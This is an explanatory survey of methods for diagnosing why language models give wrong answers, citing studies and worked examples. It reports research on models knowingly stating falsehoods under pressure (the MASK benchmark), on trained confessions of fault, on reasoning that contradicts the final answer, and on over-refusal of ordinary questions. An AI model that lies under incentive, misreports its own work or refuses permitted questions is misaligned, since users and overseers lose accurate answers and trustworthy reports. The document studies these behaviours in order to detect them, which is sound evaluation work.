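| **Sufficient context** | Misread evidence, faulty reasoning, false document or wrong reference answer | Overcaution | Evidence used, or stored knowledge |
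| **Insufficient context** | Guess, learned falsehood or other failure to abstain | Appropriate abstention | Stored knowledge, inference or luck |

Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly judged whether the text was sufficient to answer the question in 93% of 115 deliberately difficult examples. Checking whether the reference answer appeared in the text gave the correct judgment in 81%.

The leading models that Joren and colleagues tested gave right answers 35% to 62% of the time when the context was insufficient. Some of these were lucky guesses on yes/no questions, and for others the models combined partial evidence with stored facts. A right answer therefore doesn't show that the model relied on the documents it was given. Models also abstained less often when they had documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84% of questions without them and 52% with them.

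Wrong answers were harder to explain when the context was sufficient. In some cases the model had failed to combine facts from the passages, and in others the document disagreed with the reference answer. For a substantial number of these answers, the researchers found it hard to determine the cause.

They also combined sufficiency with the model's confidence to decide when it should abstain. This usually improved accuracy on the questions the model still answered, by up to about 10%. For one combination of model and dataset, adding sufficiency gave no improvement.

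This check can easily go wrong. A common shortcut treats a context as insufficient if it lacks the documents that annotators marked as relevant. Kochergin and Konovalov (2026), in *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, found that 28% to 72% of such contexts still contained the answer, and that the share was higher for better search systems. A small model answered 62% to 67% of these mislabelled cases correctly, compared with 1% when it had no documents. Using the shortcut would therefore attribute many errors to retrieval even though the model's context contained the answer.

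False documents cause the opposite mistake. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) replaced the right answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one, and telling small models to abstain didn't solve the problem. A model that repeats the false passage has read its evidence accurately, so the fault lies in the source or in the model's failure to question it.

A single label for a whole question can also be too coarse. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) uses questions that the documents only partly cover, so a good response answers some parts and abstains on the rest. An investigator should therefore judge whether the documents are sufficient for each claim.

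Recent diagnostic tools check early on whether the model's context was sufficient. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an officer who is wrongly told that an insurance policy covers damage from a burst geyser. If the exclusion clause never reached the model, retrieval failed. If the clause was in the context and the answer contradicted it, the model failed. If the context was complete and the answer agreed with it, a person should check the reference answer and the judge. This rule matched the planted cause in 91% of 600 simulated errors, though real cases are probably less clear-cut.

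Even missing evidence can result from bad reasoning. *Doctor-RAG* (2026) separates searches that failed from searches that the model never made because its earlier reasoning had gone wrong. The first mistake is hard to locate in a long chain of searches. Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026), in *When Failures Propagate*, planted faults at known steps. In one experiment with three-step questions, a method that looked for missing evidence found 91% of the faults planted at the first step and none of those planted later. But it attributed 96% of all failures to the first step, so the 91% is little evidence that it can locate faults.

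### Separate guessing from knowing misstatement

A model that guesses doesn't necessarily misreport anything. Because most tests reward guesses, Kalai and colleagues want developers to change the scoring of existing tests instead of adding more tests for hallucination. The effect of scoring is easy to calculate. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an admission of ignorance earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *m* points. A guess with probability *p* of being right has a positive expected score only if

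*p* > *m* / (1 + *m*)

With a penalty of 3 points, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

An investigator can state such a rule in the prompt and ask again. If the model then answers "I don't know", the original answer was probably a guess. Experiments by Kim and colleagues suggest this can work, since merely allowing "I don't know" replaced most of the confabulations with expressions of uncertainty. If the model keeps its answer, it may have learned a falsehood, misjudged its chance of being right or failed to follow the rule.

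Classifying an answer as a knowing misstatement requires more evidence. A guessed date qualifies if the reasoning includes a statement that the model has no idea of the date and the answer then gives one without warning. Without such a statement, an exact but invented date is not enough to tell whether the misstatement was knowing.

*The MASK Benchmark* compares a model's statements in two kinds of session. In one, researchers ask the model neutrally what it believes. In the other, the prompt gives it a reason to say something else. A statement counts as a lie if it contradicts a consistent neutral answer, and as an honest error if it is wrong but matches the neutral answer. This separates honesty from accuracy, which many earlier tests mixed together.

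The benchmark has more than 1,500 examples. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), they apply six kinds of pressure:

- The situation encourages the model to misstate a well-known fact.
- Private instructions give the model a fact and encourage it to tell the user something else.
- The model has already stated a falsehood and comes under pressure to defend it.
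- The task invites made-up statistics.
- The model has to continue a draft that contains falsehoods.
- The user asks for disinformation.

Private instructions provide the clearest evidence, because the researchers don't have to infer what the model believes. The fact is in the prompt.

Larger models were more accurate on the benchmark but not more honest, and leading models often lied under pressure. These results show that models sometimes knowingly make false statements, but not how common this is among ordinary wrong answers, because most questions don't give a model a reason to lie. Some examples may also measure obedience, since a model that writes disinformation on request may be following an instruction that its user fully understands.

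To test one suspicious answer in the same way, the investigator can ask the question neutrally several times, then with the original prompt, and then with a prompt of similar length that removes the incentive to mislead. If the false answer appears only when the incentive is present, it becomes more likely that the model knew it was false. A difference between two prompts doesn't prove this by itself, because in HACK, harmless changes of wording also led models to give wrong answers to questions they could otherwise answer.

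### Recognising a fault when asked is not the same as hiding it

Models often fail to act on flaws they can recognise in a question. *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning* (Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on scientific questions with a serious flaw, such as a false premise or missing information. One question asks for a score based on an accuracy of 95%, a precision of 90% and a recall of 85% on balanced data. These three values can't all be correct, but GPT-4 calculated the score anyway.

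| Model | Noticed the flaw without a hint | Noticed it when invited to mention problems | Noticed it when asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 10% | 28% | 75% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14% | 25% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11% | 40% | 95% |
| GPT-4 | 35% | 49% | 88% |

The models may not have checked the question until someone asked them to. This is a simpler explanation than that they knew about the flaws and kept quiet, which an investigator might suspect after seeing only the first and last columns. The last column may overstate their ability, because every test question was flawed. A model that always replied that something was wrong would score 100%, so the test also needs sound questions.

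### Self-evaluation and trained confessions

If a model has a reason to misreport its answer, the same reason may affect its self-evaluation. In the earlier invented example with 1,000 claims, half of the flagged claims that the model endorsed were correct. If it instead endorsed false claims as often as true ones, its endorsement would carry no information, and only 35% of those endorsed claims would be correct. Error rates measured on ordinary questions won't reveal this change if the model misreports only under pressure.

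An admission is usually better evidence than a denial, because admitting a false claim makes the answer less likely to get credit. But models can also agree with an accusation because the wording of the prompt seems to call for agreement. The investigator should ask the same question about answers known to be sound and count the false admissions.

In late 2025, OpenAI researchers proposed a way to make a model's admissions of fault more reliable. They trained a model to add a "confession" after its answer, a separate report on whether it had followed its instructions and where it had fallen short. The training rewarded the confession only for honesty, and an admission didn't lower the reward for the answer. This reduces the incentive to hide a fault the model has detected, but the confession can't report undetected faults. A confession that lists no faults therefore doesn't rule out a learned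 falsehood or an error in reasoning.

### What written reasoning can and cannot show

Many 2026 models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an investigator may find the cause of an error there. The text may contain a miscalculation, a misquoted document or a note that a search found nothing. *CLExEval* (Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues, 2026) used such text to count how often a model mentioned the right medical diagnosis and then gave a different one.

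One study used 40 rare cases and prepared five versions of each, from the complete report to one without its most important clues. Two models had to write out their reasoning before giving a final response. GPT-4o-mini gave 86 wrong diagnoses, and the right one appeared in its reasoning in 68.6% of these cases. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a small medical model, gave 100 wrong diagnoses, and the right one appeared in its reasoning in 44.0% of them.

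In these cases the model produced the right diagnosis, so failing to recall its name can't explain the error. But mentioning a diagnosis doesn't show that the model believed it. Doctors routinely list several possible diagnoses and reject most of them, and a model may do the same for reasons that seem good given the remaining clues. The count doesn't separate considered but mistaken rejections from final answers that contradict the model's own conclusion, and only the latter would suggest misreporting.

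Some of the detailed percentages also come from very few cases. With the complete reports, for example, the right diagnosis appeared in GPT-4o-mini's reasoning in 100% of its failures, but it failed only twice. Those reports could also name the diagnosis, since the researchers' first change was to remove the name, so a model that mentioned it may have copied it from the report.

Ajmal M. and colleagues attribute the other 56% of HuatuoGPT's errors to knowledge gaps. This claim is too strong, because a model can have a fact stored and still leave it out of its answer. HuatuoGPT gave the right diagnosis in at least one version of 92.5% of the cases, although the versions that named the diagnosis may account for much of this.

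Automatic judges are a poor substitute for reading the reasoning carefully. Four models, given the correct diagnoses, judged 142 responses that medical experts had scored as failures. GPT-4o-mini approved 48% of them, and HuatuoGPT approved all 138 for which it returned a valid score.

A more basic problem, which *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) notes, is that a model's stated reasoning need not determine its answer. The reasoning may justify a choice the model would have made anyway, much as snowballing explanations justify an initial wrong answer. If the system allows it, an investigator can correct the suspect step and let the model continue from there. If the answer changes after the correction but not after an equally large, irrelevant edit, that step probably contributed to the error. If neither edit changes the answer, the cause may lie elsewhere.

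If a model's reasoning contains a note such as "I found no such ruling" and its answer then cites one, this is strong evidence of a knowing misstatement, unless the model found the ruling later. Reasoning without such a note is much weaker evidence of honesty, because the model may not have written down what affected its answer, and some developers show users only a summary of the reasoning, which can leave the note out.

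## Test the labels and find where they fail

A label such as "missing knowledge" is a claim about what happened inside a model, which researchers can seldom check directly. They therefore test labels indirectly, by writing questions for which they already know the cause of failure, comparing the labels with human judgement, or checking whether the remedy that fits a label works better than other remedies.

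### Write questions with a known cause

The surest way to get an error caused by missing knowledge is to ask about something the model can't have learned. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, from September 2026, applies this idea in EHQ-3000, a set of 3,000 questions in four groups of 750:

| Subject of the question | Why the model should lack the answer | Right answers without a hedge |
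|---|---|---|
| Invented people, places and works | There is nothing to learn | None possible |
| Events after the model's training cutoff | The training text ends too early | 4.8% |
| Obscure facts | Few sources mention them | 23.6% |
| A value blacked out in a made-up document | Nothing else contains the value | None possible |

The researchers tested 14 models with search and reasoning turned off. A program sorted each response into one of four classes: a refusal, a hedged answer, an unqualified right answer or an unqualified wrong one. Each model also stated its confidence in a separate turn. The overall score is

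EHQ = 0.30*R* + 0.45*A* + 0.25*C*

where *R* is the share of responses that refuse or hedge, *A* is the share that avoid an unqualified wrong answer, and *C* is 1 minus the average gap between confidence and accuracy on unqualified answers. Scores ranged from 0.31 for GPT-4o mini to 0.81 for Claude 5 Sonnet. GPT-4o mini gave unqualified wrong answers to 65% of the questions, while Claude 4.5 Haiku did so for 11%.

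A model that refused every question would do very well on *R* and *A*. To check for this, the researchers restored the missing value in 259 of the documents and asked the questions again. Models refused or hedged in 96.6% of cases when the value was missing, answered correctly in 99.2% when it was restored, and did both in 95.8%.

The other three groups have no such control, so a model that refuses most questions could appear to have good judgement. In results from Bang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B treated only 13% of invented entities as real, but it also refused 83% of ordinary questions drawn from Wikipedia.

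EHQ-3000 measures how models behave when they lack an answer but doesn't diagnose their errors. An investigator could use similar questions to test a diagnostic procedure, by running the whole procedure on the wrong answers and counting how often it labels them as missing knowledge. For questions about invented entities, any other label would be a mistake. Questions about obscure facts provide a much weaker test, because the models knew or guessed nearly a quarter of the answers, and WikiProfile suggests that strong models have stored many rare facts they can't recall.

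These questions also mostly cover one cause, missing knowledge. Questions with the documents restored could supply known cases of models failing to use evidence, but no model made more than five errors on them. Missing knowledge may also look different in ordinary use. In DECK, models mostly repeated their answers to unanswerable questions but often varied their answers to questions about rare subjects. A test that works on invented entities could therefore miss many gaps about real ones.

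### Compare the labels with human judgement

People can label a sample of the same errors, preferably without seeing the automatic labels. Cohen's kappa (*κ*) then measures how far the two sets of labels agree beyond chance, and it can be low even when raw agreement is high. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), two people checked records of AI agents' work for 17 kinds of error and agreed on 86.8% of their yes/no decisions. But *κ* was only 0.47, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 75% agreement.

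Checking a program against human labels can reveal that it is unreliable. In the EHQ-3000 study, two people classified 560 responses and agreed closely (*κ* = 0.91), but the sorting program's agreement with the final human labels was only 0.41. Of the responses that people judged to be refusals or hedges, the program counted 23% as plain answers. Its bias differed between the Claude models and the others, so even comparisons between models need some caution.

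People tend to agree less about the type of an error than about whether an answer is right. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a test of riddles from many cultures, annotators agreed well on correctness (*κ* = 0.80) but less well on error types, so the paper uses the types only descriptively.

Precise definitions may help raters agree on labels. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), two raters assigned one of seven root causes to each of 30 mistakes by automatic judges, and they agreed on 29. The paper attributes this agreement to definitions based on concrete, observable behaviour.

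"Missing knowledge" has no definition that raters can apply just by reading an answer. Someone who reads a wrong answer about the Boardwalk can't see whether the model's weights contain Oasis, so two raters could agree and both be wrong. Human labels are more useful for causes that leave traces in the text, such as a miscalculation or a misread passage, but even these labels contain mistakes. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) has a separate category for "missed" hallucinations where the human annotation itself was questionable.

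### Let a language model name the cause

Human labelling is slow, so developers often ask a language model to read each failure and explain it. Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* on 297 failures from 12 datasets. Each model described the most important problem in its own words, and a second model judged whether the description matched a human annotator's. The descriptions matched in 66% of cases for GPT-4o and 31% for a model with 1.5 billion weights.

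These figures are probably too high for everyday failures, because the annotators skipped answers with several problems. The matching was also imperfect. In a check on 50 cases, strong models correctly judged whether there was a match 85% to 90% of the time.

A model can be good at marking answers but poor at explaining what went wrong. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, had Claude Sonnet 5 inspect solutions to maths problems by twelve models in eleven languages. One label, "compositional collapse", meant that a model had noticed a necessary part of the problem and then dropped or misused it. Native speakers judged 179 of the solutions. Claude agreed with them almost perfectly about which answers were right (*κ* = 0.93), but on the collapse label they agreed only 50.7% of the time, when 45.7% would be expected by chance (*κ* = 0.09).

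The label was usable, since a second group of native speakers agreed with the first at 0.66. When Beesetty gave the same model the people's instructions, its agreement with the second group rose to 0.64, so the prompt explained most of the disagreement. However, those instructions included an example of collapse, which may have led everyone who saw it to adopt the same narrow reading.

The disagreements also revealed faulty questions. One problem asks what share of a group of puppies have spots. The Bengali and Chinese translations omit the detail that 702 of the puppies are spotted, so the text supports an answer of 11%, while the reference answer is 89%. Across 32 solutions to this problem and a second version with the same fault, the inspector identified collapse as the cause 27 times, while the two groups of native speakers did so 4 and 8 times. Many of these models had correctly solved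 the question they were given, so their apparent failures were checker errors.

Other results are mixed. In *AlphaDiana*, GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the two annotators slightly more than they agreed with each other (0.54 versus 0.47). In *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026), two model judges agreed on 71% of 600 outputs, but on none of the cases in the category for early errors that spread unnoticed through the reasoning.

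A developer should therefore check a judge's labels separately for each cause. Giving the judge more than a transcript may also help. In FinEval-KR, experts agreed with far more of the labels when the judge could compare two attempts than when a model simply named the cause.

### Check whether the matching remedy works best

If a label is right, the remedy for that cause should help more than a remedy for a different cause. A fair test applies every remedy to every group and includes a plain second attempt as a control. In this invented example, each row starts with 100 wrong answers, and the cells show how many become right:

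| Label | Ask again unchanged | Let the model reason first | Supply search results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | 5 | 12 | 70 |
| Inaccessible knowledge | 10 | 48 | 74 |

Search helps both groups about equally, so a developer who tried only search would learn almost nothing about the labels. Reasoning helps the second group much more, correcting 38 more answers than the control there and only 7 more in the first group. The steering experiment in HACK and the correction methods tested by Kim and colleagues provide real contrasts of this kind.

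Pan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Programming with Data*, used such labels in a training cycle. A judge model classified each error as a concept gap or a reasoning deficit. Their system then generated training examples that contrasted easily confused concepts for the gaps and gave step-by-step solutions for the deficits. After retraining, all nine models improved, with average gains of 0.8 to 32.7 points.

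The main experiments compare these examples with training data generated in other ways, but not with examples written for the wrong diagnosis. The gains therefore show that the new data was useful, but they are only weak evidence that the judge had told the two causes apart.

### Correct an observed share for known error rates

An imperfect test can still give a good estimate of how common a cause is, provided the investigator knows its error rates. Suppose a test catches 77% of knowledge gaps and wrongly labels 8% of other errors as gaps. The Model Knowledge Test had these rates for fabricated and misaligned text in one of its two trials. If *s* is the first rate, *f* the second and *π* the true share of gaps, the observed share is

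*p* = *sπ* + *f*(1 − *π*).

Solving for *π* gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978 and is common in medical screening:

*π* = (*p* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

The test labels 77% of gaps correctly and mislabels 8% of other errors as gaps. If it labels 56.3% of all errors as gaps, the estimated true share is (0.563 − 0.08) / (0.77 − 0.08) = 0.70. If 700 of 1,000 errors are gaps, the test labels 539 of them correctly and mislabels 24 of the other 300 as gaps, for a total of 563, or 56.3%.

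*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the formula to model judges, estimating *s* and *f* from a human-labelled sample. The formula corrects only the total. In the example, 161 of the 437 errors without the label are knowledge gaps, but the formula can't identify which ones.

The correction can fail in several ways:

- **The test can't separate the causes.** If *s* equals *f*, the formula divides by zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimate also becomes unstable when the two rates are close. With *s* = 0.45 and *f* = 0.35, a change of one point in the observed share moves the estimate by ten points.
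- **The result is impossible.** An observed share of 5% gives an estimate of −4%, because it is below the false-label rate of 8%. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) describes the same problem in medicine. A share above *s* gives an estimate over 100%.
- **The error rates are uncertain.** If they come from 100 known gaps and 100 other errors, and the observed share comes from 1,000 errors, the 95% interval around the 70% runs from roughly 60% to 80%.
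- **The error rates don't carry over.** *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used the correction on 65,704 pairs of review comments, acknowledges that it assumes constant rates across the whole set. Here, *f* depends on what the other errors are. If they were mostly learned falsehoods and the test mislabelled 30% of those, the same 56.3% would imply a true share of 56%.
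- **The units don't match.** An error rate per claim can't correct a share of whole answers. *Catching One in Five* (2026) identifies a similar mismatch in its own calculation. It also points out that if a test misses most cases, finding none says almost nothing about how common they are.

### Different causes can produce the same signals

Suppose a model always answers "the Stone Roses" when asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. It may have learned this from an inaccurate fan page. Or it may never have learned the right answer and may be using the Stone Roses as a default for questions about Manchester bands. In both cases, a search contradicts the answer, the model stands by it, and rewording the question never produces the right one.

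More questions of the same kind wouldn't reveal the mix of causes. If each cause produces this pattern 90% of the time, 100 such errors will show it about 90 times, whatever the mix. This is the multi-cause version of *s* = *f*, and no formula can recover the mix.

The investigator needs a test that should give different results for the two causes. One option is to ask where the Stone Roses played their first gig. A model that learned the falsehood should be more likely to say the Boardwalk than one that only uses the band as a default answer. If the training text is available, the investigator can also search it for the false statement.

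*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) uses extra questions to separate errors caused by missing facts from errors with other causes. Models had to pick the scientist who matched a full description and also answer separate questions about the relevant facts. Many errors remained even when the models answered the separate questions correctly, so missing facts couldn't explain all of them.

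When no available test can separate the causes, the best label is "undetermined", with a list of the causes that remain possible. Yu and colleagues similarly record a failure as confirmed, ruled out or unknown, so that a lack of evidence never counts as ruling out a failure.

### One answer can have several causes

A model may lack a fact, guess, and then present the guess as certain, even though it identified the answer as a guess in its reasoning. Such an answer involves both missing knowledge and a knowing misstatement. An investigator who tests for missing knowledge first and stops there will not record the misstatement.

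The order of the tests can greatly affect the results. In Beesetty's data, half of the 1,546 wrong solutions showed evidence of more than one type of failure. The classifier tried the types in a fixed order and kept the first match. Collapse accounted for 26% to 76% of the failures, depending on the order. Swapping two of the tests changed the most common type for eleven of the twelve models.

Running the classification again in a different order is an easy way to find this problem. The solution is to record every cause supported by evidence and report how often causes occur together. If a developer needs a single label to choose a remedy, the published results should include the rule for choosing that label.

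### A remedy can work for the wrong reason

In the largest gain reported by Pan and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 30% to 63% after training on the targeted examples. But its first score was low because it couldn't follow the answer format, and it learned the format as well as the subject from the new examples. Much of the improvement may therefore be unrelated to concept gaps or reasoning deficits.

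A gain of this kind should also appear on questions about concepts that the new examples didn't cover. Another check is to train a second copy of the model on examples with the same format but unrelated content. Only the difference between the two copies' gains would then count as evidence for the diagnosis.

A repair can also fail when the diagnosis is correct. Yu and colleagues point out that a model may incorporate a correction to one step and still give a wrong final answer. An investigator should therefore record whether the correction changed the step and whether it changed the answer.

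### Labels depend on thresholds and on the model version

If a model gives its wrong answer a P(True) of 0.55, a cut-off of 0.5 classes the answer as confident, and a learned falsehood is a likely explanation. Raising the cut-off to 0.6 classes the same answer as doubtful, and a recognised gap becomes more likely, even though the model hasn't changed.

Models use confidence scales differently, so applying one cut-off to all of them doesn't solve the problem. The EHQ-3000 study told models to report a confidence of 0 when they gave no answer. They did so in 7% to 80% of their refusals, depending on the model. Some reported values such as 0.95, possibly rating the decision to refuse.

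It helps to set cut-offs separately for each model and to report the share of unsupported answers assigned to each cause at several cut-offs. A label that changes between nearby cut-offs is best treated as undetermined.

Labels can also go out of date when the model changes. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) takes a false statement from a model's reasoning, turns it into a separate question and labels the error a knowledge gap if the model gets that wrong too. Stronger models had fewer knowledge gaps but still made many errors about facts they got right when asked separately. After an upgrade, a developer who relied on the old labels might keep adding documents when the main problem had become the model's failure to use facts it had already stored.

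Even the same version can give different results if the provider changes how it runs the model. In the EHQ-3000 study, a third of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers stopped mid-sentence, and the sorting program read the fragments as plain answers. Depending on how the researchers treated these fragments, the model could have ranked anywhere from sixth to last of 15 models.

Each label should therefore come with the model version, date, prompt and settings. After a model update, the investigator can rerun a fixed set of questions whose causes of failure are known. If the results differ, the error rates used to correct the shares need to be estimated again.

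### Long answers mix claims with different causes

A model might write a paragraph about an Oasis concert that names the wrong club, invents an attendance figure and concludes from that figure that the show sold out. The wrong club could be a failure of recall, and the attendance figure could be a guess. The conclusion follows logically from the figure, so teaching the model to reason better wouldn't fix it. One label for the whole paragraph would leave out at least two of these problems.

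Labelling each claim separately solves part of this, but it can count one mistake several times. Yu and colleagues describe a model that gives the remainder of 1024 divided by 33 as 29 instead of 1, makes three more errors of this kind, and uses the wrong values in later steps. Correcting only the final number would leave the faulty calculation in place.

Investigators record where an error starts and whether later steps depend on it. This works only if they divide the text sensibly. If one unit contains both a correct step and a faulty one, they can locate the first error less precisely. If they treat every step as dependent on the one before, an isolated error can look as if it spread.

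Two people labelled 48 reasoning records for Yu and colleagues and agreed on where the first error was in 41 of them, but the records were already divided into steps. Correcting a suspect step and letting the model continue also helps here. If a later claim changes along with the corrected one, the two should probably count as one original error.

### Search tools blur stored and retrieved knowledge

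If a model with a search tool names the Stone Roses, the name may have come from its weights, a web page or both. If the model was already likely to give this wrong answer, it may search for "Stone Roses Boardwalk first gig" and find the one page that supports it.

Models aren't yet much help in finding where a hallucination began. *AgentHallu* (2026) tested whether they could identify the step responsible for one in the record of an agent's work. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found it in 41% of cases overall and in 12% of those where the error involved tool use. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 40% on records with up to five steps to 24% on those with at least eleven. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

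A more reliable approach is to save the search queries and pages, then run the question again in two ways. The first run turns search off to show what the model produces from memory. The second supplies the saved pages with "the Stone Roses" replaced by another band. If the answer changes, that suggests the name came from the page. Both runs are needed because a model can follow a page even when it has stored the right answer.

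The investigator also has to confirm that the settings took effect. The EHQ-3000 researchers couldn't reliably turn reasoning off through the service they used, so they checked the usage reports for each response, and two models failed that check by a wide margin. A search tool could similarly run without appearing in the record. Without the search queries and pages, the investigator can't tell whether the model or its search tool was at fault, and can label the error only for the whole system.
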